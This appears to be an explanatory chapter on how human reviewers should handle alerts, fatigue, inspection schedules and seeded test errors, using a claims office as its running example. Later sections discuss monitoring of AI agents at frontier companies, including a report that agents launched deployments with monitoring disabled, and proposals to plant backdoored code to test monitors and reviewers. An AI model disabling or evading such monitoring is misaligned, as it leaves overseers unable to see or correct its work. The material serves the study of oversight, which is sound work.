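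Sixteen minutes per claim is too long. If she spent 6 minutes on each of the 30 riskiest claims, she would still catch about 3.6 errors and have 300 minutes left for others. With 120 alerts, adjusting the time for each one makes little difference. The best division, about 5.6 minutes for each of the 30 riskiest and 3.5 for each of the next 90, catches 6.8 errors instead of 6.6. The office gains far more by choosing the right claims to flag than by dividing her time precisely.

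The best number of alerts also depends on how hard the errors are to find. If the mean search time were 8 minutes instead of 2, she would catch 3.3 errors with 30 alerts, 3.0 with 120 and 1.1 with 480, so the shortest list would be best. If the mean stayed at 2 minutes but she needed half a minute to get into each file before starting to search, she would catch 3.8, 6.3 and 2.1. The shares of errors in this example are invented, and an office would have to estimate its own by auditing claims at every level of risk.

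### Capacity limits without fatigue

Computer scientists study a similar problem under the name "learning to defer". They train a system to decide some cases itself and pass others to a person, depending on who is more likely to be right. Early versions assumed that the person could take any number of cases without becoming less accurate.

Alves and colleagues' method, DeCCaF, drops the first assumption. It needs past cases with their true outcomes, at least one analyst's decision on each, the cost of each kind of mistake, and the number of cases each analyst can take in a given period. One model estimates the chance that a case is fraudulent, and another estimates each analyst's chance of judging it correctly. A program then assigns a whole batch at once to get the best expected result within every analyst's quota. Assigning cases one by one to the best analyst could fill her quota with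 easy cases and leave the hard ones to less accurate analysts.

The test used artificial applications to open bank accounts, of which 1.1 percent were fraudulent. A separate model flagged suspicious applications, and nine simulated analysts and an automated classifier each decided about a tenth of them. Alves and colleagues tried two alert rates and three ratios between the costs of a missed fraud and a false alarm. DeCCaF reduced the cost of mistakes by 8.4 percent on average. In one scenario, the mistakes per 100 flagged applications cost as much as 4.58 missed frauds with the classifier alone, 4.0 with random assignment, 3.63 with a rival method and 3.4 with DeCCaF.

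DeCCaF was significantly better than the rival in five of the six scenarios. In the sixth, it was not clearly better than random assignment. There, the model of the analysts' accuracy was worse than chance at telling their likely correct decisions from their likely incorrect ones. The model also failed in one other scenario, but DeCCaF still did well, perhaps because it could still choose which cases to leave to the classifier.

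The experiment fixed the quotas in advance, so it shows how to distribute alerts but not how many to send. The simulated analysts also never got tired. Alves and colleagues warn that on a real team, the best analyst might get the hardest cases and then look worse in her performance review. They suggest giving all analysts some randomly chosen cases so that their performance can be compared fairly.

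### Deferral to someone who gets tired

Fatigue raises the threshold for an alert because a tired reviewer is less likely to catch an error. If the claims reviewer's chance of finding an error in 2 minutes falls from 63 to 40 percent late in the day, the threshold rises from 1.6 to 2.5 percent. Answering an alert in the morning may also make her less effective in the afternoon, so the rule for alerts has to account for the whole session.

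Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, built this into a method called FALCON. Its inputs are the case, the number of cases the person has already handled in the session, and a target range for the share of cases she should get. It learns from simulated people whose accuracy first rises as they warm up and then falls:

before the peak: accuracy = start + (peak − start) × (n ÷ n₁)²

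after the peak: accuracy = floor + (peak − floor) ÷ (1 + exp(k(n − n₂)))

Here n is the number of cases handled so far, n₁ is the number at which accuracy peaks, n₂ is the midpoint of the decline, and k sets how steep the decline is. Only cases that go to the person add to n, and she doesn't recover until the next session.

FALCON learns by trial and error over many simulated sessions. It gets a reward for each correct decision, whether the person or the AI made it, and a penalty if the person's share of the work falls outside the target range. It can therefore learn to leave an easy early case to the AI so that the person is fresher for a difficult one later.

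Zhang and colleagues tested FALCON on four sets of images, including everyday objects and slides of colon tissue, in sessions of 100 or 200 images. They measured accuracy with every division of work between person and AI, from all human to all AI, and combined the results into one score, roughly the average accuracy. FALCON scored highest on all four sets, beating the best earlier method by 3.0 points on the everyday objects and by between 0.9 and 1.5 points on the others.

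The lead depended on how quickly the simulated people tired. These are the scores on the everyday objects when each method had trained on the fatigue pattern it would face:

| Simulated fatigue | Best earlier method | FALCON |
|---|---|---|
| Slight | 78.8 | 79.6 |
| Normal | 73.1 | 76.9 |
| Rapid | 67.4 | 72.4 |

FALCON also led by about 2 to 5 points when it had not trained on the specific pattern. But all the people were simulated, and their mistakes depended only on how many cases they had handled, not on the difficulty of the image. The section titled "Real-world Human Studies" uses a published curve for radiologists, whose correct recall of cases fell from 78 to 66 percent over 100 mammograms. Zhang and colleagues applied that curve to the colon slides without any radiologists taking part.

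Reviewers may not follow the curve of declining vigilance. The large English trial of breast screening found no decline in vigilance within batches of mammograms. A system that assumed one would needlessly take cases away from readers who were still working well and make more of the decisions itself.

In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) describe a system that learns from past sessions how a person's accuracy changes, without assuming a particular curve. It can also use the results of that person's recent decisions. They tested it with the records of people who had labelled simple pictures online. Among these people, nine who had passed the official attention checks still became less accurate, by more than 10 percentage points, between the first and second halves of the session.

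When Mou and colleagues replayed three annotators' real answers, their system was more accurate than a standard one by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points. The last difference could be due to chance, since each person gave only 200 answers. A second test simulated a radiologist whose accuracy varied over the working week in a pattern taken from a published study. The system did better there too, but Mou and colleagues had exaggerated the variation to make differences between the methods easier to see.

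Most of the improvement on the picture task came from knowing the usual pattern of a session. In simulations, withholding all feedback about the person's recent answers lowered performance by at most 0.36 points. Feedback helped more when the person departed from the usual pattern, but the claims office rarely has any. A system that has stopped sending her cases can't detect that she has recovered, so Mou and colleagues suggest sending an occasional case to check. They warn that managers could use such records to monitor individual workers.

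### More alerts than a tired reviewer can use

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) used a simulation to study how many alerts a system should send to a reviewer who gets tired. The test set contains 125 actions that a coding agent might take, such as installing software or deleting files. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. Fixed rules and a language model gave each action a risk score, and any action that scored above a threshold went to the reviewer.

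If reviewers' tiredness is ignored, it is best to send almost every action to a person. Turan treated letting through an action that should be blocked as 50 times as bad as a needless alert. The risk scores also separated dangerous actions from safe ones poorly, so the system had to send nearly all the safe ones to catch every dangerous one.

Turan then assumed that the reviewer is perfectly reliable up to a certain number of reviews. Each review after that lowers her reliability by 2 percentage points, until she catches only 20 percent of dangerous actions. "Dangerous" here includes actions that needed approval.

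| Reviews before she tires | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if she reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The best rate is below 100 percent in every row, because unnecessary reviews tire her before later, more dangerous actions arrive. The best policy still sends her far more actions than her capacity, such as 80 when her capacity is 10. This is because, in this model, even a tired reviewer catches one dangerous action in five, while unreviewed actions always get through. If exhaustion made her approve everything, or if she could refuse to answer more alerts, the best rate could be quite different.

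The result follows from the fatigue curve that Turan assumed, and no human reviewer took part. The labels are also one person's judgement, and three reviewers simulated by a language model agreed only moderately when they labelled the same actions. Turan presents the result as a reason to study real reviewers. It is useful mainly for showing that such a study should measure how the hit rate changes with the number of alerts while the dangerous actions in the stream stay the same.

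### Graded alerts and ranked lists

A yes-or-no alert hides how risky the detector rated each decision. In the claims example, 12.8 percent of the 30 riskiest decisions are wrong, compared with 4.3 percent of the next 90. If all 120 alerts look the same and the reviewer has time to open only 30, she will see 1.9 errors on average. If the alerts show which decisions are riskiest, she can open those 30 and see 3.8.

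Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested graded alerts in "Likelihood Alarm Displays" (1988). Participants performed a tracking task while judging whether a set of numbers indicated a signal. An automated monitor told them how likely a signal was, using either colours or synthetic speech. These alerts improved how participants divided their attention between the tasks, and did not necessarily demand more of it. The monitor's information was useful by design, so this laboratory study doesn't show how people treat graded alerts whose grades are unreliable.

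Grading alerts could also lead people to ignore the lower grades. In the claims example, the 90 amber alerts contain as many errors as the 30 red ones. A reviewer who learned to answer only red alerts would miss half of the flagged errors, although each amber claim is risky enough to be worth checking.

A ranked list goes further by removing the alert threshold. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (Joshi, Gormley and colleagues, 2025) describes one at Delphi, a Carnegie Mellon University research group that monitors up to 5 million data points a day for outbreaks and faulty data. Delphi first tried conventional statistical alerts and got tens of thousands a day. The reviewers gave up on them and browsed the data by hand, often guided by the news, so they missed events in smaller regions. They also couldn't tell whether few alerts meant a calm day or badly set thresholds.

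The new system scores each data point by how far it departs from what was expected and puts the most unusual series first. Over three months of use, reviewers recorded events 54 times as fast as with the older browsing tool and about 5 times as fast as with a bare version of the ranked list. They recorded up to 49 events in a session, compared with one or two before. They never had to revise an event, but had made at least three revisions with the bare list over a similar period.

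Joshi and colleagues call the older arrangement an alert-based system, but by the time of the comparison the reviewers had abandoned the alerts and were searching by hand, so the figure of 54 doesn't show that ranking is 54 times as good as alerting. Only three reviewers took part, using the systems one after another, and the improved version also had better filters, maps and forms for recording events. Nobody counted the events that reviewers missed, so the study measures how fast they recorded events, not what share of all events they found.

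A ranked list appeals to the claims office mainly because it can't produce more work than the reviewer has time for. She starts at the top and stops when her shift ends. The drawback is that she has cases to check even on a day when all the decisions are right. If the list also shows calibrated risks, she can stop as soon as they fall below the threshold at which a look is worthwhile. If she runs out of time before reaching that point, the office can see that it needs another reviewer.

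### When to interrupt and what to show

An alert that arrives while the reviewer is halfway through another file delays her by more than the time it takes to answer, because she then has to find her place again. Bailey and Konstan (2006) compared interruptions in the middle of a task with the same interruptions between tasks. People interrupted in the middle took 3 to 27 percent longer over their main tasks, made twice as many errors and were more annoyed.

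In the claims office, the system can usually hold an alert until the reviewer closes the current file. At 4 minutes a file, this delays the alert by a few minutes at most, which does almost no harm if the payment goes out overnight. Holding alerts would be a poor policy for rising pressure in a chemical reactor, or for a coding agent that is about to delete a database, unless the agent also waits.

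An alert should include evidence that helps the reviewer check it. If it shows only "high risk", she has to search the whole file. If it shows the date of treatment next to the date the policy began, she can confirm the conflict in seconds. Suppose such evidence halves her mean search time to 1 minute. With the same 120 alerts and 4 minutes for each, she would catch 7.5 errors instead of 6.6.

In the experiment with animal news articles, people caught far more wrong answers when they saw passages from the source than when they saw an AI's explanation. The claims alert should therefore show the reviewer the documents that conflict and let her open the rest of the file. She may still check the highlighted conflict, find it harmless and close a file that contains a different error.

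At Delphi, reviewers could compare a suspicious series with those of neighbouring regions and see how its score had changed as new data arrived. They generally spent more time on each series as the designers added such features. Joshi and colleagues take the extra time as a sign of deeper analysis, which fits the reviewers' comments. But extra panels also take time to read, and the study doesn't separate reading time from time spent on deeper analysis.

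### How many alarms an hour?

The process industries, such as oil refining and chemicals, have published numerical limits for alarms. EEMUA 191 is a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, and ISA-18.2 is a standard from the International Society of Automation. Both express the limits as average alarm rates for one operator during normal operation.

| Average alarm rate | EEMUA 191 | ISA-18.2 |
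|---|---|---|
| One every 10 minutes | Very likely acceptable | Very likely acceptable |
| One every 5 minutes | Manageable | About the most an operator can manage |
| One every 2 minutes | Probably too demanding | Above the maximum |
| More than one a minute | Very likely unacceptable | Above the maximum |

Averages can hide short bursts of alarms, so ISA-18.2 also treats more than 10 in 10 minutes as a flood and recommends keeping floods to less than 1 percent of the time. For example, two operators at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before an explosion there in 1994.

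The figures rest mainly on surveys of control rooms and the experience of engineers and operators, including work by Bransby and Jenkinson (1998) for Britain's Health and Safety Executive. This is reasonable evidence about what operators find manageable, but much weaker evidence about how many faults they miss at each alarm rate. Measuring missed faults would require an experiment that varies the number of alarms while keeping the faults the same. ISA-18.2 describes its targets as approximate and states that the right number depends on the process, the operator's skill and the kind of alarm. It also states that a low rate alone doesn't make an alarm system acceptable.

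Over a 480-minute shift, one alarm every 10 minutes adds up to 48 alarms, and one every 5 minutes adds up to 96. The best of the three options in the claims example was 120 alerts, more than either limit. Plant operators have to run the plant as well as answer alarms, and a fault can get worse while they decide what to do. The claims reviewer has no other job, and her files can wait. If she also had to answer the telephone for half the day, she would have only 2 minutes for each of the 120 alerts and would catch about 4.9 errors instead of 6.6.

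## How often should a person inspect when nothing has been flagged?

If a detector raises no alerts, the decisions may all be right, or they may contain errors it can't detect. Suppose the claims office loads a new table of exchange rates and one rate is wrong. The system then overpays every invoice in that currency. The detector compares each payment with the invoice, but it converts the currency with the same table, so the amounts match and it flags nothing. A reviewer who opens only flagged claims won't catch the error.

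Detectors can also fail without any sign. Gan and Gan recommend repeatedly testing an automated checker on new cases from current work, because a drop in its sensitivity (d′) can reveal a failure before anyone declares one.

AI companies already rely heavily on the absence of alerts. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) compiles what the companies have disclosed about supervising their own AI agents. On Anthropic's most-used internal platform, automated monitors flag one or two in every thousand transcripts of the agents' work. That comes to about 100,000 flags a week, of which people read about 50. People therefore read at most about one transcript in a million, and only ones that a monitor has flagged. The paper also reports that OpenAI's agents have launched deployments with monitoring disabled, where the absence of flags provides no information about whether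 anything went wrong.

### The best interval between inspections

Suppose a failure like the wrong exchange rate continues until someone finds it, and a person inspects the system every T hours. Each inspection takes c minutes, so inspections cost c/T minutes per hour. Failures begin at random moments, at a rate of λ per hour, so the average failure has been running for half an interval when the next inspection comes. If an undetected failure does d minutes of damage per hour, the average damage is λdT/2 minutes per hour. The total cost per hour is:

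c/T + λdT/2

A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest where c/T² equals λd/2, which gives:

T = √(2c/(λd))

If the claims system fails once every 200 hours, an inspection takes 10 minutes, and a failure does 60 minutes of damage an hour, T is √(20 ÷ 0.3), or 8.2 hours, which is about once a shift. At that interval, inspections and damage each average about 1.2 minutes per hour.

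Because of the square root, the office doesn't need precise figures. If it thinks failures are four times as common as they are, it inspects twice as often as it should, and its total cost is only 25 percent higher than necessary. The extra cost is the same if it thinks failures are a quarter as common as they are, in which case it inspects half as often as it should.

The formula assumes that failures are rare compared with inspections and that every inspection finds any failure that is present. If an inspection finds it only with probability h, the average failure lasts T(1/h − 1/2) hours, because it survives some inspections. The best interval becomes:

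T = √(c/(λd(1/h − 1/2)))

When an inspection has a one-half chance of finding an existing failure (h = 1/2), the time between inspections, T, falls from 8.2 to 4.7 hours. Even with these more frequent inspections, the average failure lasts 7.1 hours, compared with 4.1 hours when inspections always find the failure.

This correction assumes that each inspection has an independent chance of catching the error. If the reviewer always opens the same summary page, which doesn't show exchange rates, she will miss the wrong rate at every inspection. Changing what she looks at would then help more than shortening the interval.

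### When inspecting more often finds less

Inspecting more often can also make each inspection less effective. Suppose the reviewer finds 80 percent of failures when she inspects every 8.2 hours, but only 50 percent when she inspects every 4.1 hours. By the formula above, the average failure lasts 6.1 hours in both cases. The office has doubled the time it spends on inspections without finding failures any sooner.

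One reason for such a fall is that she finds something in a smaller share of her inspections. With one failure every 200 hours, about one inspection in 24 follows a new failure if she inspects every 8.2 hours, compared with one in 100 if she inspects every 2 hours. The luggage experiments showed that people miss more when there is rarely anything to find.

Another reason is that the office may shorten each inspection to make time for more of them. Suppose she needs an average of 5 minutes to find a failure. If she inspects for 10 minutes every 8 hours, she finds 86 percent of failures at each inspection, and failures last 5.3 hours on average. If she instead inspects for 2.5 minutes every 2 hours, she finds only 39 percent each time, but failures last just 4.1 hours because she soon looks again. However, if she needs the first minute of each inspection to get her bearings, failures last longer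 with the short inspections, averaging 6.7 hours compared with 5.6 hours with the long ones.

EU rules allow airport security officers to read X-ray images for no more than 20 minutes at a time. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for security screening, cites an airport study in which detection fell after 10 minutes under a high workload, by 2 percent at first and then faster. But Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020), in *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, found no decline over an hour of simulated screening, with or without breaks, although breaks made people less distressed. These results concern the length of an inspection, not the interval between inspections, so the claims office can't use them to determine where more frequent checks stop being worthwhile.

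### How many outputs to sample

The reviewer inspects the claims system by reading a sample of unflagged decisions. If 2 percent of decisions are wrong and she catches every error she sees, checking 149 decisions gives her a 95 percent chance of finding at least one error (1 − 0.98^149 ≈ 0.95). The rule of thumb Lijo uses, 3 divided by the error rate, gives 150.

She can miss errors when she checks. In one minute, she has a 39 percent chance of finding an error that is present, so each one-minute check has only a 0.8 percent chance of finding one. She needs about 380 of these checks for the same 95 percent chance, which takes 380 minutes, compared with 688 minutes for 172 four-minute checks. But if she needs half a minute to get into each file, two-minute checks are quicker than either.

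A sample of 380 contains 7.6 errors on average, and she finds only 3 of them, so the office should have someone else examine part of the sample thoroughly before it estimates the error rate.

A reviewer who finds one error learns that errors exist, but learns little about how common they are. The office would need to check around 750 claims, judging every one correctly, to estimate a 2 percent error rate to within about 1 percentage point. A sample can also miss a small group. If one clinic sends 5 of every 1,000 claims and the system gets all of them wrong, a random sample of 149 claims has a 47 percent chance of including none from that clinic.

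*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies track defects in random samples of the work their systems produce. For each output, they would record whether a person reviewed it, how much AI helped with the review, and whether any defect was found during the review, afterwards, or only once the output was in use. Recording when defects were found would help a company see what its reviewers had missed, though only for defects that someone eventually found.

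### Dodge's plan for continuous inspection

Checking a fixed sample takes the same time whether the system is working well or failing. In 1943 Harold Dodge, a statistician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, published an inspection plan for production lines in which the amount of checking depends on the results. An inspector checks every item until a set number in a row are good, then checks only a random fraction. As soon as one of the sampled items is bad, the inspector returns to checking every item.

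If p is the error rate, i is the number of good items required in a row, and f is the fraction sampled, the long-run share of items inspected is:

f ÷ (f + (1 − f)(1 − p)^i)

Suppose the claims office requires 50 correct decisions in a row and then samples one in ten. The table compares checks that find every error with one-minute checks, which find 39 percent of errors. In both cases, the reviewer corrects the errors she finds.

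| Decisions wrong at first | Inspected, perfect checks | Still wrong afterwards | Inspected, one-minute checks | Still wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 12% | 0.4% | 11% | 0.5% |
| 2% | 23% | 1.5% | 14% | 1.9% |
| 4% | 46% | 2.2% | 20% | 3.7% |
| 10% | 96% | 0.4% | 45% | 8.2% |

If the reviewer catches every error in the claims she inspects, the plan removes the largest share of errors when the system's error rate is highest. At an error rate of 10 percent, she rarely gets through 50 claims without finding an error, so she inspects nearly every claim. At any steady error rate, the share of claims still wrong after review never rises much above 2.2 percent.

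One-minute checks remove most of this protection. An error the reviewer misses counts as a correct decision, so she completes her run of 50 and moves to sampling too soon. If 10 percent of decisions are wrong, 8.2 percent are still wrong afterwards. Before relying on the plan, an office needs to know how many errors its reviewers catch. It also needs spare reviewing time, because a sudden return to full inspection could multiply the reviewers' work tenfold.

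Random selection matters because a predictable sample is easy to avoid. If the reviewer opened every tenth claim, a dishonest claimant who could time his submissions could repeatedly send nine false claims and then a genuine one for her to inspect. With random selection, he would get an average of nine false claims through before she opened one and returned to full inspection. He would then have to send 50 genuine claims before trying again. Even if she caught every false claim she opened, up to 9 of every 60 claims, or 15 percent, would be undetected fraud, compared with 90 percent under the predictable rule.

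A sample can be biased even when no one is dishonest. If ten clinics always submit their claims one at a time in the same order, a reviewer who checks every tenth claim sees claims from only one clinic. Reviewers who pick their own samples may choose short or familiar files. Having a computer draw the sample at random prevents both problems.

### Prompts that demand a response

The transport industry has used timed prompts for decades to keep people attentive when nothing seems wrong, but it is easier to get someone to respond to a prompt than to inspect anything.

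An officer alone on a ship's bridge at night may fall asleep. The International Maritime Organization's 2002 standard for bridge watch alarms specifies a timer of 3 to 12 minutes. When it runs out, a light comes on. If the officer doesn't reset the timer within 15 seconds, an alarm sounds on the bridge, and after another 15 seconds it sounds where the master or a backup officer can hear it. After another 90 seconds, or up to 3 minutes on larger ships, it alerts other crew members.

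The escalation is useful because it brings someone else to the bridge. But one press of a button resets the timer, so the alarm shows only that somebody is awake and nearby, not that the officer has looked at the radar or out of the window. Crews can also leave the alarm off, as on the cargo ship *Lysblink Seaways*, which ran aground in Scotland in 2015 with a drunk officer on watch.

Trains prompt their drivers much more often. In the US, the interval in seconds is 2,400 divided by the track speed in miles per hour, or 40 seconds at 60 miles an hour, so the train travels about two-thirds of a mile between prompts at any speed. Using controls such as the throttle or horn also restarts the timer. If the driver does nothing, the train brakes.

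With so many prompts, drivers can learn to press the button by reflex, even when they are drowsy. A missed prompt is therefore more informative than an answered one. Hildebrandt, Rohmert and Rutenfranz (1974) found that German train drivers' failures to respond peaked around 3 in the morning and 3 in the afternoon, which suggests that the device detected severe sleepiness. But a button press could not show whether the driver had read the last signal.

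Cars that steer themselves under supervision can monitor the driver more directly. UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers systems that assist with steering and speed while the driver remains responsible. The car must warn a driver who looks away from the road for more than about 5 seconds, escalate if the driver doesn't respond, and eventually stop. Tracking the driver's eyes comes closer than a button to ensuring that the driver checks the road, but a driver can look at the road without noticing a hazard.

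Drivers also adapt to the prompts. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group funded by insurers, reported on 14 people who drove a Tesla with its Autopilot system for a month. They received 3,858 attention reminders over about 12,000 miles on Autopilot. They usually responded within about 3 seconds, often by nudging the steering wheel, and the number of reminders that escalated fell by nearly two-thirds after the first week. But as the month went on, their attention left the driving sooner after each reminder ended. They had learned to stop the reminders without necessarily watching the road. With only 14 drivers and one kind of car, the study can't show how common this is.

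The claims office could ask for more than a button press. Every two hours, its system might pick a random paid claim and ask the reviewer to type in the treatment date from the scanned invoice. A correct answer would show that she had opened the document, but not that she had considered whether the decision was right. To test her judgement, the office needs decisions it already knows are wrong.

### Planted threats in airport baggage

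Airports test judgement in this way with threat image projection. Software sometimes adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to a bag's X-ray on the officer's screen. An officer who suspects something presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the threat was projected. If it was, the system removes the image and the officer checks the bag again; otherwise, colleagues search the bag.

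The second reading is essential because a bag with a projected gun could also contain a real knife. Officers who are told that no image was projected may think the bag is safe, but the message should make them more suspicious.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, studied 1.2 million projected threats seen by 728 officers at a European airport over four years. The system added threat images to 2.9 percent of bags. To check whether officers' scores reflected how well they detected real threats, they compared the scores with results from 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Officers who found more projected threats also did better in the covert tests. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with nearly 50 percent higher odds of passing.

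Officers caught 79 percent of the real items, a lower rate than for projected ones, so a score of 90 percent on projected items doesn't mean that an officer would find 90 percent of real bombs. The scores also leave out false alarms, because the airport's records mixed them with legitimate objections to items such as large bottles of liquid. A higher score may therefore reflect a greater readiness to raise alarms rather than a better ability to tell threats from harmless items.

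Judging one person takes many projected threats. When the average hit rate was below 90 percent, about 100 per officer were enough to compare groups. Sending an individual for retraining requires a more reliable score, which took an average of 214. By the last six months, hit rates had risen so high that even comparing groups took 189 per officer, and more than half the officers had seen fewer than that. Officers may have become better at the job or learned to recognise the stored images. The airport replaced at least 10 percent of those images each year.

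Some projected threats are easy to recognise as fakes. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger asked 51 officers to rate 600 images, and the officers judged 34 percent unrealistic. In some, the threat seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. In others, it lay where no attacker would put it, as with a gun on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65 percent of images with loose items in a tray but 8 percent of those with a bag. Riz à Porta and colleagues still recommend projecting some threats onto trays, because officers might otherwise be less attentive to trays.

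### Do seeded errors change the base rate?

Real bombs are so rare that nearly every threat an airport security officer finds is a fake one projected into the X-ray image. Airports project these images partly to counter the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss more targets when targets are rare. Officers then see threats more often, even though real ones remain just as rare. Buser and colleagues could not measure how much this helps officers detect real threats, because every officer in their data worked with projected ones.

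Laboratory evidence suggests that short bursts of practice can help people who search for rare targets. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) gave people practice in which targets were common and told them whether each answer was right. This kept them from becoming too reluctant to report a target when targets were rare again. Such practice may suit an office that doesn't want errors planted in its live work.

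Errors in the claims office are already more common than bombs at airports. If the office adds errors to 3 percent of files, the reviewer sees errors in about 5 percent of files instead of 2. Suppose this makes her object more readily but leaves her sensitivity unchanged. If her hit rate rises from 75 to 85 percent, her false alarm rate rises from 5 to 10 percent. In 1,000 ordinary claims, she catches 17 errors instead of 15 but makes 98 needless objections instead of 49. If a missed error wastes 200 minutes and a needless objection wastes 20, the office saves 400 minutes but loses 980. Seeding for this purpose would be justified only if missed errors did much more harm, as they do at airports.

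Seeding is still useful for measurement. An earlier comparison of two daily quotas needed about 150 errors under each, which would take more than 60 shifts at 120 files a shift. If the office seeded 5 percent of files, it would have 150 known errors after 25 shifts. However, if it seeded only during tests, errors would be unusually common then, and the measured hit rate might overstate the rate at other times. Seeding at the same rate all the time would avoid this problem, because the office would be measuring its normal conditions.

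Gan and Gan add that the test must include verified clean cases, to count false alarms. They estimate that the standard error of d′ is about 0.25 with 100 wrong cases and 100 clean ones, and that increasing the clean cases to 400 reduces it to 0.16. The result applies only to the kinds of error in the test.

### Seeding errors in the output of AI systems

It is difficult to write test errors that resemble real ones, as two projects that tested AI reviewers on scientific papers found. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), researchers planted 100 errors in papers, 10 in each, and AI models found the first set too easily for the test to be useful. To make harder errors, the researchers had to delete text, such as the sentence that explained how a study had calculated its main measure. Similarly, an office that tests its reviewers only with altered numbers might not learn that they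 have trouble noticing missing documents.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a more careful design, in which the researchers made four copies of each paper, one clean and three with four errors each. The errors ranged from subtle to blatant, and spreading them over three copies kept them sparse enough for each copy to resemble a typical paper. The clean copy let the researchers count false alarms. They caution that the mix of errors may differ from what occurs naturally. Both projects tested software, so they are useful as guides to building a test but not as evidence of how people would perform.

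The claims office could copy real errors found on appeal into new files. It would then have to remove each seeded error whether or not the reviewer found it, so that no letter goes out if she approves a seeded refusal. Once she has given her verdict, the system should restore the original decision and return the file for an ordinary check, as an airport officer reads the bag again. The office should also keep seeded files out of its error statistics and any data it uses to train the claims system.

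Pistillo and colleagues propose a similar test for AI developers. A company would plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden way in for attackers, throughout its agents' work and report what share got past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. They cite as precedents airport screening and the US requirement that clinical laboratories process samples whose results the regulator knows but the laboratory doesn't. They also propose planting flawed proposals among major decisions, such as whether to release a model, and counting how many the people responsible override.

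Researchers have planted failures to test automated monitors, but Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the people who review what those monitors flag. Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands tested users who approve an agent's actions, which is a different job. A published share of missed flaws would also need to separate those missed by the monitors from those missed by the reviewers. If 90 percent of planted flaws reached a person and that person caught 75 percent of them, about a third of all the planted flaws would get through, but readers could not tell from that total whether the monitors or the person had missed them.

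Such a test would be slow because humans review so few transcripts. At 50 transcripts a week, with 3 percent of them seeded with a flaw, it would take more than a year to collect results on 100 flaws. Adding 10 seeded transcripts a week would shorten this to 10 weeks, but one in six transcripts would then contain a planted flaw. Reviewers might guess that they were being tested, and Pistillo and colleagues warn that people behave differently when they suspect this.

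Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest that an organisation could respond to a missed planted error with a break, a change of task or retraining. One miss is weak evidence of degraded judgement, though they call it direct evidence. A reviewer who catches 75 percent of errors when fresh would, even without tiring, miss at least one of four planted errors on 68 percent of her shifts. The claims office would do better to combine results over many shifts and compare the share of planted errors caught early and late in the day.

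Mitchell and colleagues also warn that a measure becomes less reliable when people work to improve their scores on it. Some airports reward or penalise officers according to their scores on projected threats. If officers can recognise badly projected images, they have a reason to look for signs of a fake, which doesn't help them find real bombs.
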